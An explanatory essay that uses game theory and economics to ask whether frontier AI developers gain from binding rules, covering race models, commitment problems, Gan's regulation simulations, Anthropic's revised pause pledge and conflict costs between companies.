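# Whether powerful AI developers gain from binding rules on their own conduct

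## What counts as powerful, binding and a gain

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. In late 2026, several of these companies are asking for laws that would restrain them. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke in favour of strict limits within hours of each other. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called Anthropic's plan "regulatory capture", or rules shaped to serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (WLRN, 2026) reports that President Trump had already asked in September when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

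The question is whether a leading developer is better off accepting rules it cannot drop at will, and when it would prefer them to unrestricted competition. Possible gains include more trust from partners, less money spent on fighting, a smaller chance of a disaster that ruins everybody, weaker competitors, a more predictable government, and safety from attack by those who fear the company's rise. Whether the public also gains is a separate question, which affects the company's decision only when the public can reward or punish it. Whether the developer gains depends heavily on how far ahead it is, how hard the rules are to escape, and who assesses the gains and losses.

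### How far ahead a developer is

A developer can lead by only a few weeks, so that a rival's next release may put it second. It can lead by enough that rivals cannot soon catch up, which gives it time to turn better models into customers, capital and computing power. Or it can be a dominant developer, so far ahead that rivals, customers and governments can no longer easily resist or replace it. A developer that is a few weeks ahead has to worry about its rivals' haste and may be willing to give something up to limit it. A dominant developer has little to fear from rivals, so it needs some other reason to accept limits.

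Only the lead of weeks is well documented today. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has counted how long each model led. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then through June 2026, 17 models held the top place, starting with Claude 3 Opus, and their median stay was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 stayed the longest, at 98 days. When the count ended, OpenAI's best model scored 161.29 and Anthropic's scored 161.00. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so this gap of 0.29 is worth roughly a week of progress. It is also far smaller than the margin of error on either score.

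Epoch counts changes of lead between models, even when both belong to the same company. When o1 reached the top, it displaced o1-mini, another OpenAI model, which had led for 96 days. OpenAI was therefore in front for 194 days in a row, more than six months. Epoch also counts any higher score as a change of lead, however small the increase. And a public index gives little information about models that companies keep to themselves, so the true gap between two companies could be wider or narrower than the published one. OpenAI and Anthropic both have such models, and VandeHei and Allen mention that many of their staff think the strongest ones are too dangerous to release.

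Even with these corrections, the figures do not show a lead too large for rivals to close soon. GPT-4's lead came closest, but it ended after about a year. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months.

Dominance over government is harder to measure. Eleven weeks after the first of the autumn's appeals, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. This is poor evidence that the companies are beyond the state's reach, because they had asked for a law, and a government can decline to regulate without losing the ability to do so.

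### How firmly a rule binds

A binding rule is a limit on conduct that a company cannot lift on its own, or cannot break without others penalizing it. Much of what developers call a commitment barely meets this definition or does not meet it at all.

A published policy is the weakest form of binding, because the company that wrote it can rewrite it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes several precautions that Anthropic, the company he heads, has taken voluntarily and hopes "to formalize over time". He adds that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that AI cannot be built safely, but nobody outside Anthropic can hold it to that. A company may still have a reason to keep its policy. Amodei also says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and a company that drops such a practice may lose the recruits it attracted.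 The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September is also in this category because it is voluntary, and AP reports in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that it remains unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

A contract is firmer, since the other side can sue. But the remedy is usually compensation, so a rich enough company can break the limit and pay, and the other side can always agree to waive it. A corporate charter is harder to change. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that commits directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Managers cannot change this commitment by themselves, but directors and shareholders can if they act together.

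A company can influence a statute with penalties only by lobbying; the decision is otherwise not its own. Under the Frontier Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that refused to comply could face civil or criminal penalties, WLRN reports.

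But how much a statute binds a developer depends on its terms. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* describes a draft bill from Anthropic that would let the government block a model only for an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and only the Commerce Department could bring the case, in a single federal court. A company could do a good deal of harm below those thresholds without risking a halt under this law. Similarly, a law that requires risk reports may bind a company only to writing them. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks a determined company could game such reports, and he points out that Anthropic already keeps one safety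 framework for California's disclosure law and another that it treats as the real one.

The most binding constraint is a technical limit that cannot be undone, though clear examples are scarce. A developer can delete a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, but a company that has trained a model once can usually train it again. An irreversible limit would probably have to be built into hardware that the company does not control. This ranking is only rough, since a contract with ruinous damages can constrain a company more than a statute with a trivial fine.

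How firmly a rule binds is also a separate matter from how many companies it covers. Self-binding means accepting a limit voluntarily, whether or not anyone else does, while a common rule binds every competing developer at once. Anthropic plans to test a 14-day wait between finishing an advanced model and using it in research on its successors, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), but Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on everyone, four to six times as long. A company might propose a longer wait for everyone because it would lose much more by waiting alone than by waiting with its competitors. It might also be asking for more than it expects to get, and the two explanations can't be distinguished from the figures alone.

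### When to count the gain, and for whom

A company that accepts a rule knows the odds but not the outcome, so the rule can be a gain when judged beforehand and a loss when judged in hindsight. Similarly, a homeowner who buys fire insurance and never has a fire has lost the premiums, but the purchase was still sensible. The problem is worse with rules against disaster, because a catastrophe that a rule prevented leaves no trace. Afterwards the company sees only what it gave up by following the rule, and it may also have learned that it would have won the race outright. It is then tempted to break the rule because it judges the rule in hindsight.

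A company's gain is also distinct from its country's. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* separates a commercial, a national and a human view of AI development. If American law made every American developer wait 90 days before using a new model in research, the companies would keep roughly the same order among themselves, but the country might lose some of its lead over China. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and at one point by only four, according to Epoch AI. The wait would delay a model's use in research but not its sale, so it would set progress back by less than three months, but it would recur with every generation. Amodei pairs his request with a demand for stricter controls on chip exports to China, which makes sense if he expects the rule to reduce the national lead and wants the government to restore it by other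 means.

Managers are a third group to consider when judging whether a developer gains, because they may care about salary, reputation or their own survival in ways that shareholders do not.

### A race in numbers

The figures that follow are invented. Suppose two companies, a leader and a rival, compete for a prize worth 100, and a disaster along the way would destroy the prize for both. In game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a payoff is what an outcome is worth to a player. Each company's expected payoff here is the prize multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster and by that company's chance of winning.

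If both companies develop at full speed, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster, and otherwise the leader wins 70 percent of the time. Its expected payoff is 100 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 49. If only the leader slows down to let safety work catch up, the chance of disaster falls to 22 percent, but the leader's chance of winning otherwise falls to 40 percent. Its expected payoff is then 100 × 0.78 × 0.40, or about 31. If a common rule slows both companies, the chance of disaster is 5 percent and the leader otherwise wins 60 percent of the time, for an expected payoff of 100 × 0.95 × 0.60 = 57. The leader therefore does best under the common rule and worst when it slows down alone.

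This ranking depends on the danger of racing, *d*. The race is worth 70 × (1 − *d*) to the leader, which equals 57 when *d* is about 19 percent. Below that, the leader prefers to race. At 10 percent, racing is worth 63. Two executives who agree on everything else can therefore disagree about the law because one fears the technology more. AP quotes Amodei's estimate of a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes very badly. That estimate covers the future as a whole, not an unrestricted race, so it is only weak evidence that he puts *d* above 19 percent.

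The rule must also reduce the danger. Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, and the example depends on his being right. If the danger were 30 percent whatever anyone did, the common rule would be worth only 42 to the leader, and the leader would race.

The leader's gain also depends on how much of its lead it keeps. With the other figures unchanged, the leader gains from the rule as long as its chance of winning under it stays above 52 percent. If the rule raised that chance above 74 percent, the leader would want it even if racing were perfectly safe, which is the suspicion behind the charge of regulatory capture. A rule would wipout the leader's gain if it shrank the prize by more than about a seventh, either because the prize came later or because others reached the customers first.

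The figures so far treat disaster as zero, which is close to how shareholders see it, because they cannot lose more than they invested. A manager who expects to live through the disaster or die in it may count it as a loss of 100. For that manager, the race is worth 19 and the common rule 52, and the break-even danger falls from 19 percent to about 11. Slowing down while the rival races is worth only 9, so even this manager keeps racing unless the rival is held back too.

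Why the two companies don't just agree to slow down depends on the rival's payoffs and on a fourth case, in which only the rival slows down. Suppose that in that case the danger is 22 percent and the leader wins 85 percent of the time. In each cell below, the leader's expected payoff comes first.

| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Leader races | 49, 21 | 66, 12 |
| Leader slows down | 31, 47 | 57, 38 |

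The leader does better by racing whatever the rival does. It gets 49 rather than 31 if the rival races, and 66 rather than 57 if the rival slows down. The rival also does better by racing, getting 21 rather than 12 if the leader races and 47 rather than 38 if the leader slows down. Both therefore race, although both would do better if both slowed down. This outcome is an equilibrium because neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

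Promising to slow down would not stop the companies from racing. If they agreed to slow down and the rival kept its word, the leader could raise its payoff from 57 to 66 by racing anyway. A promise is credible when the other side can see that the promiser will still want to keep it when the time comes, so the leader's promise is not credible. This is a commitment problem, in which a promise would benefit both sides but nobody believes it because the promiser will later gain by breaking it.

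A large enough penalty can make the promise credible. The leader gains about 9 by cheating and the rival slightly less, so an expected penalty of 10 would deter both. If inspectors caught half of violations, the penalty would have to be nearly 20, a fifth of the prize. Few contracts or fines impose penalties close to a fifth of a prize as large as the one these companies have in mind.

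## What a developer earns and loses by giving up an option

A penalty that restrains two racing companies helps each by restraining the other, but a company can also gain from a penalty that applies to it alone. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Someone who decides in isolation can ignore an extra option, but if his partners act on a guess about what he will do, the option can hurt him because they will protect themselves in case he uses it.

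Schelling noted that textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of a corporation. Few people would lend a corporation money or sign a contract with it if they couldn't sue it, so the right is useful to the corporation even though it sounds like a burden. Another of his examples is a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would free his victim if he could be sure that the victim wouldn't go to the police. The victim promises silence but will have no reason to keep quiet once he is free. Schelling advises the victim to confess to something that the kidnapper could use to blackmail him.

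### A customer who stays away

Suppose a customer is deciding whether to build its business on a developer's AI platform. If the customer builds there and the developer doesn't copy its work, each earns 10. If the developer copies what the customer has built and takes over its business, the developer earns 15 and the customer loses 5. If the customer stays away, both get 0. These figures are invented, like those for the race.

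The customer can predict that the developer will prefer 15 to 10, so it stays away, much as lenders avoided kings who could cancel their own debts. The developer therefore gains nothing from being free to take over the business. Now suppose a court would make the developer pay 6 for a takeover. A takeover would then be worth only 9, so the developer would rather leave the business alone. The customer builds, and the developer earns 10 without paying the penalty. Any penalty above 5 has this effect if the court always finds out about a takeover.

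A developer with a good reputation needs the court less. If the customer thinks the developer will keep its word with probability *p*, building is worth 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) to the customer, which is positive when *p* is above one third. Such a customer builds even without a penalty, and a developer that cares only about this one deal can then break its word and take the 15. So a penalty is worth most to a developer that customers have little reason to trust, and it may cost a trusted developer money.

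### Strong firms that invited competition

Chip makers with a monopoly on a new design have sometimes licensed it to a competitor, a practice called second-sourcing. Andrea Shepard (1987) and Joseph Farrell and Nancy Gallini (1988) explained it as a way of giving up an option. In Farrell and Gallini's account, a buyer must spend money to design its product around a chip, after which the seller can raise the price. Suppose the chip is worth 10 to the buyer, redesign costs 4, and making the chip costs 2. A monopolist would charge close to 10 after the redesign, leaving the buyer about 4 worse off, so the buyer doesn't redesign. If a second supplier holds the price to 5, the buyer gains 1, and a seller that keeps half the orders earns 1.5 per chip ordered instead of nothing. Shepard's account is about quality, such as prompt delivery, which a seller cannot easily promise in a contract but must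 provide when it has a competitor.

Intel licensed its early personal computer processors to AMD, partly because IBM did not want to depend on one supplier. Intel kept the 386, introduced in 1985, to itself. By then computer makers had built their products and software around Intel's designs, and Intel had less to gain from reassuring them.

Ronald Coase (1972) described a monopolist whose future sales compete with its present ones. Suppose a developer can sell permanent copies of a model, at no cost to itself, to 100 companies that value a copy at 10 and another 100 that value it at 4. If it could bind itself never to charge less than 10, it would earn 1,000. Without that commitment, it would want to cut the price to 4 after selling to the first group so that it could sell to the second, so the first group waits. If buyers are patient and the developer can change its price on any day, Coase's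 reasoning implies that the price drops to 4 almost at once and the developer earns 800. Losing the option to cut prices is therefore worth 200 to it. Coase suggested that a seller could make the promise credible by agreeing to buy the goods back, or could avoid the problem by renting them out. Frontier developers mostly charge for access to their models, which is a form of renting, so they may have little need for this promise. The example also shows that a company can gain at its customers' expense by binding itself.

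### When the limit earns nothing

A developer gains from a binding rule only if the customer acts first, can see the limit and is free to stay away. If the customer has already built on the platform and cannot leave, the rule only lowers the developer's earnings from 15 to 10. A developer therefore has most reason to bind itself before its customers commit, and to regret doing so afterwards.

If customers cannot see the limit on a developer's conduct, they treat that developer like any other and stay away, so the developer gives up an option and gets nothing in return. This is a practical problem for AI developers because customers can read a published policy but can't easily check what happens inside the company.

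A customer can lose the freedom to stay away when a technology becomes necessary. Suppose all the customer's competitors use AI, and the customer would lose 8 by going without it. The customer will then build on the platform even though it expects to lose 5 from a takeover. The developer earns 15 if it is unbound and 10 if it is bound, so it refuses the rule.

### A rule-bound AI and the people who exploit it

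In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) study people who let AI agents deal with strangers for them. Each person chooses between a "moral" AI that can only cooperate and an unconstrained AI that can also defect, or take advantage of its partner. Everyone sees which AI the other side uses, and at first nobody can refuse to deal. In their example, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one side defects, it earns 5 and its partner earns 0.

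Some people in the model are selfish and always defect if they can. The rest are conditional cooperators, who get an extra 3 in satisfaction when both sides cooperate, so they are willing to cooperate if they expect the same in return. Nobody can tell which type a stranger is. Without the moral AI, conditional cooperators cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population. Below that level, everyone defects and earns 1.

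The moral AI solves this problem for some of them. A conditional cooperator who meets someone using it knows that person will cooperate, and so cooperates too. When nobody else has adopted the moral AI, choosing it raises the payoff from 1 to 6, counting satisfaction, if the partner is a conditional cooperator, and lowers it from 1 to 0 if the partner is selfish. If conditional cooperators are a share *x* of the population, choosing it raises the expected payoff when 5*x* is greater than 1 − *x*, so some of them adopt it once their share is above one sixth.

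But selfish people can also see the limit, and they exploit it. If one third of a population are conditional cooperators, Ao and Wu's formulas imply that 60 percent of them, or a fifth of the population, use the moral AI. Leaving aside the satisfaction of cooperating, its users earn 1.0 on average, conditional cooperators with an unconstrained AI earn 1.4, and selfish people earn 1.8. The moral AI has raised everyone's earnings except those of its own users, who keep it only because they value cooperation for its own sake. Ao and Wu assume that types who earn more become more common over time, so conditional cooperators decline to one sixth of the population, at which point nobody wants the moral AI.

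This is a theory without data, and human preferences presumably change too slowly to matter to a developer's plans. The basic model's finding that selfish people never choose the moral AI is more relevant, because a company that cares only about profit is in the same position.

This changes when people can refuse to deal. Ao and Wu show that everyone, including selfish people, may then use the moral AI and turn away anyone who doesn't, and each then earns 3. This outcome isn't guaranteed, because selfish people still come out ahead in some other equilibria. So a profit-seeking company has a reason to offer a rule-bound product if enough of its partners insist on one and can do without those who don't comply.

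If people see the other side's AI only half the time, conditional cooperators must make up a third of the population, instead of a sixth, before any of them adopt the moral AI. If instead the limit fails one time in ten, the required share falls slightly, from a sixth to about 15.5 percent, because partners still mostly trust the user, who occasionally gets to defect. A developer might therefore prefer a rule that occasionally fails to one that never does, as long as its partners tolerate the failures.

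### Rules against discretion

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government that picks the best policy afresh at each date can do worse than one that follows a fixed rule. In one of their examples, it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, so the government announces that it will not pay for dams there. But people know that the government will want to protect the houses once there are enough of them, so they build. Similarly, once an invention exists, a government could do good by letting everyone copy it despite the patent, but inventors who expected this would invent less. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is best at the start but stops being best after others have acted on it.

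The argument depends on the rule-maker knowing in advance what the rule should require. Otherwise, a fixed rule may require the wrong thing, and the loss can outweigh the gain in trust. Suppose there is a probability *q* that the developer will lose 40 by keeping its promise to the platform's customer, perhaps because the customer's product has become dangerous to support. If the developer can never break its promise, its expected payoff is 10(1 − *q*) − 40*q*, which is negative once *q* exceeds 20 percent. If it can break the promise for a penalty of 6, it does so in an emergency, and its expected payoff is 10(1 − *q*) − 6*q*, which stays positive until *q* reaches 62.5 percent.

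In this example, the best penalty is just large enough to remove the ordinary temptation of 5 and small enough to accept in an emergency. Such a penalty is harder to design for a rule against catastrophe, because a company about to win the race has a very strong temptation to break the rule and can describe that temptation as an emergency.

### Six ways to slow a lab

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines rules that must be written before anyone knows how productive safety research is. In Gan's model, a lab divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard, which is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet. The regulator wants to cap the hazard but also to limit delay, because a rival could take the lead if the lab is delayed too long.

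The numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, going from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The lab can delay by up to 12 months. Gan sets the productivity of safety research to match another of the group's judgments, that a regime of outside risk assessment would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent.

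The table shows how many percentage points the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent. Negative figures mean it rises. Gan tuned each rule separately at each level of productivity to delay the lab by 12 months, except the safety floor, which causes no delay.

| Rule | What the lab must do | Fitted productivity | A quarter of it | One and a half times it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety | 58.6 | 15.3 | 68.1 |
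| Pause with safety | Stop research on stronger models for a time and give its computing power to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 65.5 |
| Safety floor | Move computing power from customers to safety | 29.1 | 7.4 | 41.0 |
| Pause, all customers | Stop all research for a time and only serve customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 16.7 |
| Ceiling | Keep the hazard below a cap, slowing down as needed | 10.5 | −24.5 | 60.1 |
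| Lagged model | Do research with an older model | 6.8 | −12.1 | 20.3 |

The ceiling works well if safety research is productive and very badly if it isn't. A lab that learns slowly must develop slowly to stay under the ceiling, which can increase the danger overall because a low hazard that lasts for many months can add up to more danger than a high one that ends quickly. The two rules at the top of the table move computing power from research on stronger models to safety, and help in every column.

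A real regulator could not retune the rule, because it would not know the productivity. When Gan keeps the ceiling at its original setting, the ceiling delays the lab by 12 months if productivity is as fitted, 25 months if it is half that, and 52 months if it is a quarter. A developer that agrees to a ceiling therefore does not know whether it will be delayed by one year or more than four. Compute floors delay the lab by 12 months in every case, but the risk still varies with productivity, so the developer does not know how much safety the delay will provide.

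The finding that a ceiling can raise the risk is less robust than the finding about delay. In these comparisons, Gan resets the underlying danger so that full speed always carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If the danger stays fixed, halving productivity raises the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 93.5 percent. The ceiling lowers it to 88.1 percent, and the delay is still almost 33 months.

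A lab can keep both promises only if it can gain enough safety knowledge in the time available. Without that knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the lab has to halve it 5.8 times. If all computing power goes to safety research and productivity matches the fitted value, each halving takes 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling takes about 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay. If productivity is below 0.57 of the fitted value (17.2/30), no policy can keep both promises.

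Gan also describes a policy that keeps both if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The lab puts everything into safety for a year and then repeats the full-speed path. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so the same research needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. If productivity is 0.69 of the fitted value, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Gan's bounds don't settle whether a lab can keep both when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of that value.

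Under this policy, customers lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years. They lose all of the value over the first two years, because they get nothing until month 30. A company that depends on revenue or new investment might not survive that long. If the regulator can rule out anything below the fitted productivity, another version of the policy reduces the loss to 4.1 percent over five years, though customers still lose about half the value over the first two. Better knowledge of safety research therefore makes the loss from binding much smaller. This gives a developer a legitimate reason to wait before it accepts a strict rule, but a developer that only wants to avoid the rule can use the same reason as an excuse.

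Gan's figures are judgments, not measurements, and the model assumes that the lab obeys. It also treats the rival as a fixed limit on delay, so it leaves out the possibility that competitors catch up sooner than expected during a pause.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic (2023) made a promise of this kind in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of precautions that become stricter as models become more capable. Anthropic promised to pause the development of stronger models, delay their release, or both, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the precautions for the relevant level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement from the same year, says that the company was adopting the policy unilaterally and that the pause commitment was perhaps its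 most notable aspect. Anthropic kept the substance of the commitment through version 2.2, of May 2025, in which it promised to restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate.

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the general promise. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". The company has replaced fixed requirements for future models with a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. It also promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

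Anthropic (2026) says that the old policy pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, and that the third level of precautions proved feasible at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, adds that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. If the pledge helped bring about these frameworks and laws, Anthropic got some of the response from others that Schelling's argument predicts, although the laws mostly require companies to publish and follow their own safety frameworks rather than to pause.

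Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. The first is that tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, since its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge but longer studies remained ambiguous. The second is that the political climate had turned against regulation. The third is that a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements, such as a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers. The research organisation RAND called that standard "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement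 to Business Insider.

According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken a promise, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. Many now expected the company to make some effort but nothing that would interfere much with its business. Critics also asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

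Some of these reasons answer this better than others. Anthropic learned after 2023 that the tests were ambiguous, and a sensible rule would have allowed for that. Competition is a weaker excuse because the company had foreseen it. A footnote to the first version said that Anthropic would not relax its standards merely because other companies' models were equally dangerous, since doing so risked a "race to the bottom". Kydland and Prescott's argument is about this kind of change, where a promise becomes unattractive for reasons that were visible when it was made. In Anthropic's favour, it announced the change openly and made it before it ever had to pause in a way that would benefit its competitors.

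The pledge was hardly a binding rule. Under version 3, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to oversee its mission. The first version also provided for revision, and Anthropic lists three further versions by 26 May 2026. Anyone who joined the company or praised it because of the pledge did so before Anthropic lifted the limit, but Anthropic faced no penalty for lifting it beyond some loss of trust.

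### Promises that depend on rivals

Version 3 contains conditional promises. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to match it, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are as good. If one competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

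If Anthropic's promise in 2023 had been conditional in this way, Anthropic would not have had to withdraw it because of competition. In the previous section's race between two companies, the leader gains about 9 by breaking its promise if the rival slows down, but about 18 if the rival races. A penalty of 10 is therefore enough to hold the leader to a promise that applies only if the rival slows down, but not to an unconditional one.

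But the penalty is still necessary, because a conditional promise removes a company's fear of slowing down alone but not its temptation to race while the other slows down. Even if both companies make such promises and face a penalty of 10, there are two equilibria. In one, both slow down. In the other, both race without penalty, because each promise applies only if the other company slows down, and neither gains by slowing down first. Since either outcome is possible, the companies would still need some way to start slowing down together.

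They would also need to know whether the conditions hold. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information and have to use its judgment, which leaves the decision to the company that benefits from a convenient answer. The conditions may also rarely hold. The leading developer changes so often that a developer seldom has clear evidence of a lasting lead, and one careless competitor is enough to cancel the promise to match the others. In the likely case, where Anthropic is not far ahead and not all its rivals are careful, version 3 contains no general promise to delay. It does require the board and the trust to approve the risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that competitors already pose.

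A conditional promise would probably also have earned Anthropic less in 2023, because the recruits and outsiders who admired the pledge could see that the company was accepting a burden that others had not. Making a promise depend on what rivals do also suits only promises that are about rivals. The platform's customer wants to know that the developer will not take over its business. A promise that lapses as soon as another developer takes over a customer's business would not persuade it to build.

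## The cost of conflict and predation when there are no rules

The customer in the previous section could protect itself from a developer by staying away. That does not work against predation, which means using superior strength to take what others would otherwise sell, keep or withhold. Predation usually has drawbacks even for a developer strong enough to do it, so such a developer may still have a use for rules. Its victims will guard what they own or produce less of it, and other strong companies will want the same things.

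Most economic models leave out these costs because they assume that property is secure and costs nothing to protect. The economics of conflict drops that assumption. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya 2025) defines conflict as a situation in which each side pays for efforts that work against the other's. War, lawsuits and lobbying all fit this definition. The cost of conflict is the total that all sides spend or destroy in fighting over something, including what they spend to guard it.

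Conflict costs whole countries a lot. World military spending was about 2.3 percent of world output in 2023. Skaperdas and Vaidya claim that conflict costs far more than the output economies lose because taxes and trade barriers distort people's choices. They estimate that loss at 0.5 to 2.5 percent for taxes and at most 0.2 percent for trade barriers. Military spending alone is within the range for taxes, so their claim depends on adding wars and crime. For example, they cite Pinotti's estimate that a surge in mafia activity cut output per person by 16 percent in two regions of southern Italy. Companies that sue each other and lobby against each other do much less damage than the mafia, so these figures are only a loose guide to what AI developers might lose.

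### A contest between unequal companies

A simple model shows how the cost depends on relative strength. Two companies compete for a prize worth *V*. The stronger one spends *x* and the weaker one *y*, and the loser doesn't get its money back. In the contest Gordon Tullock made popular in 1980, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If the stronger company has an advantage, so that each dollar it spends counts as *a* dollars, its chance of winning is *ax*/(*ax* + *y*) and its expected payoff is *aVx*/(*ax* + *y*) − *x*. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) reports that Grossman and Kim (1995) used a contest of this kind to distinguish attack from defence, since a defender often gets more out of the same weapons.

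Each company raises its spending until one more dollar adds one dollar to its expected winnings. An extra dollar adds *aVy*/(*ax* + *y*)² for the stronger company and *aVx*/(*ax* + *y*)² for the weaker one. Both expressions must equal 1, so *x* = *y*, and each company spends *aV*/(1 + *a*)². The stronger company wins with probability *a*/(1 + *a*), so it expects to net *a*²*V*/(1 + *a*)², and the weaker one *V*/(1 + *a*)².

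The table gives the results for a prize of 100. The last column shows what the stronger company would get if the two stopped fighting and divided the prize in proportion to their chances of winning.

| Advantage *a* | Each spends | Total waste | Stronger nets | Weaker nets | Stronger's share if they divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 37.5 | 56.25 | 6.25 | 75 |
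| 9 | 9 | 18 | 81 | 1 | 90 |

When *a* is 3, the stronger company gains from any enforceable division that gives it more than 56.25, and the weaker one gains from any that gives it more than 6.25, so many divisions would benefit both. Like the agreement to slow down in the earlier race, a deal must be enforceable, because if one company stopped spending, the other could take the whole prize by spending almost nothing.

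A more dominant company can demand a larger share of the prize, but a rule saves it less. Dividing the prize according to each side's odds of winning doubles the stronger company's payoff when *a* is 1, but raises it by a third when *a* is 3 and by only a ninth when *a* is 9. If the rule also cost the stronger company 10 in inspections and paperwork, the company would accept it at *a* = 3, where it saves 18.75, but refuse it at *a* = 9, where it saves 9.

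A leader may also refuse to divide the prize because it expects its advantage to grow. At *a* = 3, dividing gives it 75, but if it can soon raise *a* to 9, it will net 81 by fighting. The weaker company can foresee this, which may tempt it to attack early.

### What the simple contest leaves out

In the original contest, fighting destroys nothing except the money spent on it. If the fight also destroys half the prize, a company with *a* = 9 nets only 40.5. Dividing the intact prize would give it 49.5 more, about twice what an equal company gains by dividing the prize in the original contest. So a dominant developer that cares little about saving money on lawyers may still want a rule against a kind of fighting that could ruin the market for everybody.

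More than two companies are developing frontier AI. If *n* equal companies compete, each nets *V*/*n*², so three companies waste two thirds of the prize between them and five waste 80 percent. If the prize is worth 100, each of the five nets 4, whereas an equal division would give it 20. A common rule therefore saves more when more companies compete, although more of them have to agree to it.

Some of this spending benefits others, though. Skaperdas and Vaidya reserve the term "pure conflict" for efforts that benefit nobody else. Athletes train to beat each other, but spectators enjoy the better match. Likewise, a developer that competes by training a better model creates something customers will pay for, so the size of the prize is not fixed. The percentages in the table therefore fit lawsuits, lobbying and security better than they fit research budgets.

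They also depend on how much an extra dollar improves the odds. Economists model this by raising each side's spending to a power *m*, which Hirshleifer called the decisiveness of conflict. The table assumes that *m* is 1. If it is one half, both companies spend half as much, and the waste at *a* = 3 falls from 37.5 to 18.75. In 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of such formulas. According to *War and Conflict in Economics*, a later review, laboratory and field data often confirm the basic predictions of conflict models but also raise important challenges to how economists build them.

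Peace could be either easier or harder to keep when companies deal with each other repeatedly. They can punish each other for breaking a deal. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that winning a fight can improve a company's position for years, while a settlement has to be renegotiated each time. A company that cares a lot about the future might therefore fight now, even though settling would leave it better off in the short run.

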